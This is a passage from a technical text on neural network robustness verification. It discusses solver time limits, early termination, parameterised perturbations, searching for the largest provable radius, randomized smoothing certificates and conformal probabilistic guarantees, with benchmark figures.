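The 2026 running times for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks give a small example. On the first 46 instances, all of them robust, ACT's results add up as follows:

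| Time allowed | Solved by ACT | Gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 29 | – |
| 10 s | 36 | 7 |
| 30 s | 45 | 9 |
| 100 s | 46 | 1 |

Raising ACT's time limit from 10 to 30 seconds was worthwhile, but raising it from 30 to 100 seconds gained only one proof. This pattern comes from one solver on one set of instances. α,β-CROWN finished all 46 instances in about three seconds or less, so changing the solver would have helped more than any change to ACT's limit.

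In König's portfolio results, giving Neurify and Verinet an hour each instead of half an hour would have gained at most one CIFAR-10 instance. They solved 963 with half an hour each and could have solved at most 964 with an hour, because only nnenum solved the other 8 of the 972 solvable instances. On MNIST, BaDNB solved 1,171 instances in 77 seconds and only 1,188 in an hour.

A curve can be flat for reasons other than the difficulty of the remaining instances. BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because it did not support their structure or hit other technical problems, which a longer time limit would not fix. More memory may not help either. When König gave nnenum 30 GB instead of 3 GB on the MNIST networks, nnenum solved few additional instances because many runs that had run out of memory now timed out.

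To choose a time limit for a large run, one can test a random sample of perhaps 50 images with a generous limit and plot the number solved against time. If the curve is still rising at the end, the trial limit was too short to show where it levels off. If the curve was flat over the last tenfold increase in time, most of that time is probably better spent on other images.

Timeouts can account for most of the total running time. In Kaulen's 60,000 runs on networks with certified training, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which took about 832 hours. Doubling the limit could have added up to another 832 hours.

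In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos address this waste by ending some runs before the time limit. They aim to predict during the search whether a run is likely to finish. The quantities described in the previous section, such as the lowest bound and the number of open cases, are natural inputs to this prediction. König's thesis also covers this approach.

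On the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, 1,433 of the 10,000 runs timed out. A rule that identified and stopped 80% of these after 100 seconds would save about 287 hours. If it also stopped 50 runs that would have finished, the unsolved share would rise from 14.3% to 14.8%. The 80% and the 50 runs are assumptions for illustration. Stopping early can leave more images unsolved and so widen the interval for robust accuracy, but it can't create a false proof.

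### Letting fewer parameters vary

If every solver times out, the property may be broader than necessary. A pixel box allows any pattern of changes, including many that no camera or weather condition would produce. If the relevant changes can be described by a few parameters, one can put a function that generates the changed image in front of the classifier and let only those parameters vary.

Brightness and contrast are a simple case. Each pixel xᵢ of the original image becomes

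x′ᵢ = a xᵢ + b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.05 and 0.05.

For a given image the xᵢ are constants, so this is an ordinary linear layer with two inputs, a and b. Keeping the result between 0 and 1 takes a few extra ReLUs. A pixel box that covers the same changes would need a radius of up to 0.15, or about 38/255, which is far larger than the radii at which solvers prove robustness on CIFAR-10. A solver can instead split the ranges of a and b. The proof then covers every combination of brightness and contrast in the range, but not noise, blur, or a shadow over half the image.

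A trained generator can model changes that have no simple formula. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark joins an image generator to a controller that normally works from camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. In 2026, nine solvers solved all 60 instances of this benchmark. On the distorted MNIST digits, six solvers solved all 72 instances, including n2v, which solved only 35 of 200 on TinyImageNet.

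These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces glare on the runway, the proof doesn't cover glare. A real photograph may also differ slightly from every image the generator can produce, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to it. For this reason, it helps to check how well the generator reproduces real photographs that were not in its training data.

The MetaRoom benchmark loses this advantage because its properties give each pixel a separate range instead of varying the single camera parameter. Its camera movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but covering 1 mm either way in steps of this size would take about 100 separate proofs. If the projection were inside the network, a solver could work directly on the single movement parameter, provided it could bound the projection.

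Engineers can also relax the requirement on the network's output. The competition's object-detection benchmark, Yolo, accepts a result if at least one predicted box still detects the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties. For traffic signs, an engineer might require only that a stop sign is never classified as a speed limit. This leaves fewer classes to rule out, but the guarantee still allows the network to mistake a stop sign for any sign that isn't a speed limit.

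### A smaller radius or a retrained network

Verifying a smaller radius gives the same kind of guarantee, but it no longer covers input changes between the new radius and the old one. One can set a total time budget and search for the largest radius the solver can prove, rather than guess the new radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives an algorithm for this search, which takes a starting interval, a desired precision and a time budget, and returns lower and upper bounds on the critical radius.

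The algorithm improves on a plain binary search by lowering the upper bound to a counterexample's actual distance from the image, which may be less than the radius tested. For example, if a query at 8/255 returns an image that differs by at most 6.4/255, the upper bound becomes 6.4/255 instead of 8/255. However, attacks often change some pixels by the full radius tested, and then the bound drops no further than it would in a plain binary search.

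The solver can also reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that it ruled out in earlier queries. If a combination can't lead to a counterexample in a box of radius 8/255, it can't in the smaller box of radius 4/255 either. But a conflict found in the smaller box may not hold in the larger one, which contains more images.

Retraining changes the network but leaves the property to be proved the same. Certified training can make the proofs much easier, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The guarantee then applies only to the new network, not to the old one, which may still be running in a product.

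### Randomized smoothing

The remaining choice is to accept a small probability of error. Randomized smoothing does this by building a new classifier from the original network. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class.

Suppose the network gives the correct class on a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Moving the image by a distance r shifts the noise by the same distance. In the worst case, the share of correct answers falls to

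Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). With σ = 0.25, a share of 97.7% gives R = 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons or layers, so the method works on networks far too large for branch and bound.

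The true share p is unknown, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the correct class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. The largest radius the method can certify from that sample is therefore about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

The certificate covers every change within R, including one chosen by an attacker, and the only uncertainty comes from sampling. But it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so anyone who relies on it has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which takes many passes through the network for each image.

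R is also a distance in the 2-norm, √(Στᵢ²), and not in the maximum norm. If each of d input values changes by ε, the 2-norm of the change is ε√d. A 2-norm radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only 0.5/√d:

| Images | Inputs d | Guaranteed maximum-norm radius | In brightness steps of 1/255 | 2-norm radius needed for 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.018 | 4.6 | 0.11 |
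| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| Traffic signs, 64 pixels a side | 12,288 | 0.0045 | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 1.52 |

On ImageNet, the radius of 0.5 covers changing a single value by almost half of its full range, but not changing every value by one brightness step. A maximum-norm proof at 1/255 covers the second change but not the first, so neither guarantee is simply stronger.

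Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the ImageNet images they tested at a 2-norm radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. Both results are older, so they are a lower bound on what is now achievable. The nearest exact result is from 2026, when α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties for an ImageNet network. Eighteen properties are too few to give a certified accuracy, and some let only one pixel change.

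### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods give a guarantee for the original network, but only for random inputs. The user chooses a distribution over the box, draws m inputs from it, and records a score for each, such as how far the margin falls. For a new input from the same distribution, the chance that its score exceeds the largest recorded one is at most 1/(m + 1). With 999 samples, the new score stays within that maximum with a probability of at least 99.9%.

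Two competition solvers, NNV and its successor n2v, include a method that gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. Kaulen and colleagues report that, according to NNV's developers, this method scales better to large networks and inputs than their other methods. The competition's tables combine proofs and probabilistic guarantees under "verified", which is one reason to be careful with results such as NNV's 2025 total on CIFAR-100.

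If 100,000 random inputs all keep a positive margin, then with 99.9% confidence, counterexamples make up less than 0.007% of the distribution. In high dimensions, an attack can still find such rare counterexamples easily.

Suppose an MNIST network's margin is linear and depends equally on all 784 pixels, as in the earlier sampling example, and 15% of the worst possible drop is enough to change the class. Fewer than one in a trillion uniform samples would then be a counterexample, but a gradient attack would find one in its first few steps. A conformal guarantee therefore suits random sensor noise, if the sampling distribution matches the noise, but not an attacker who can choose the pixel values.
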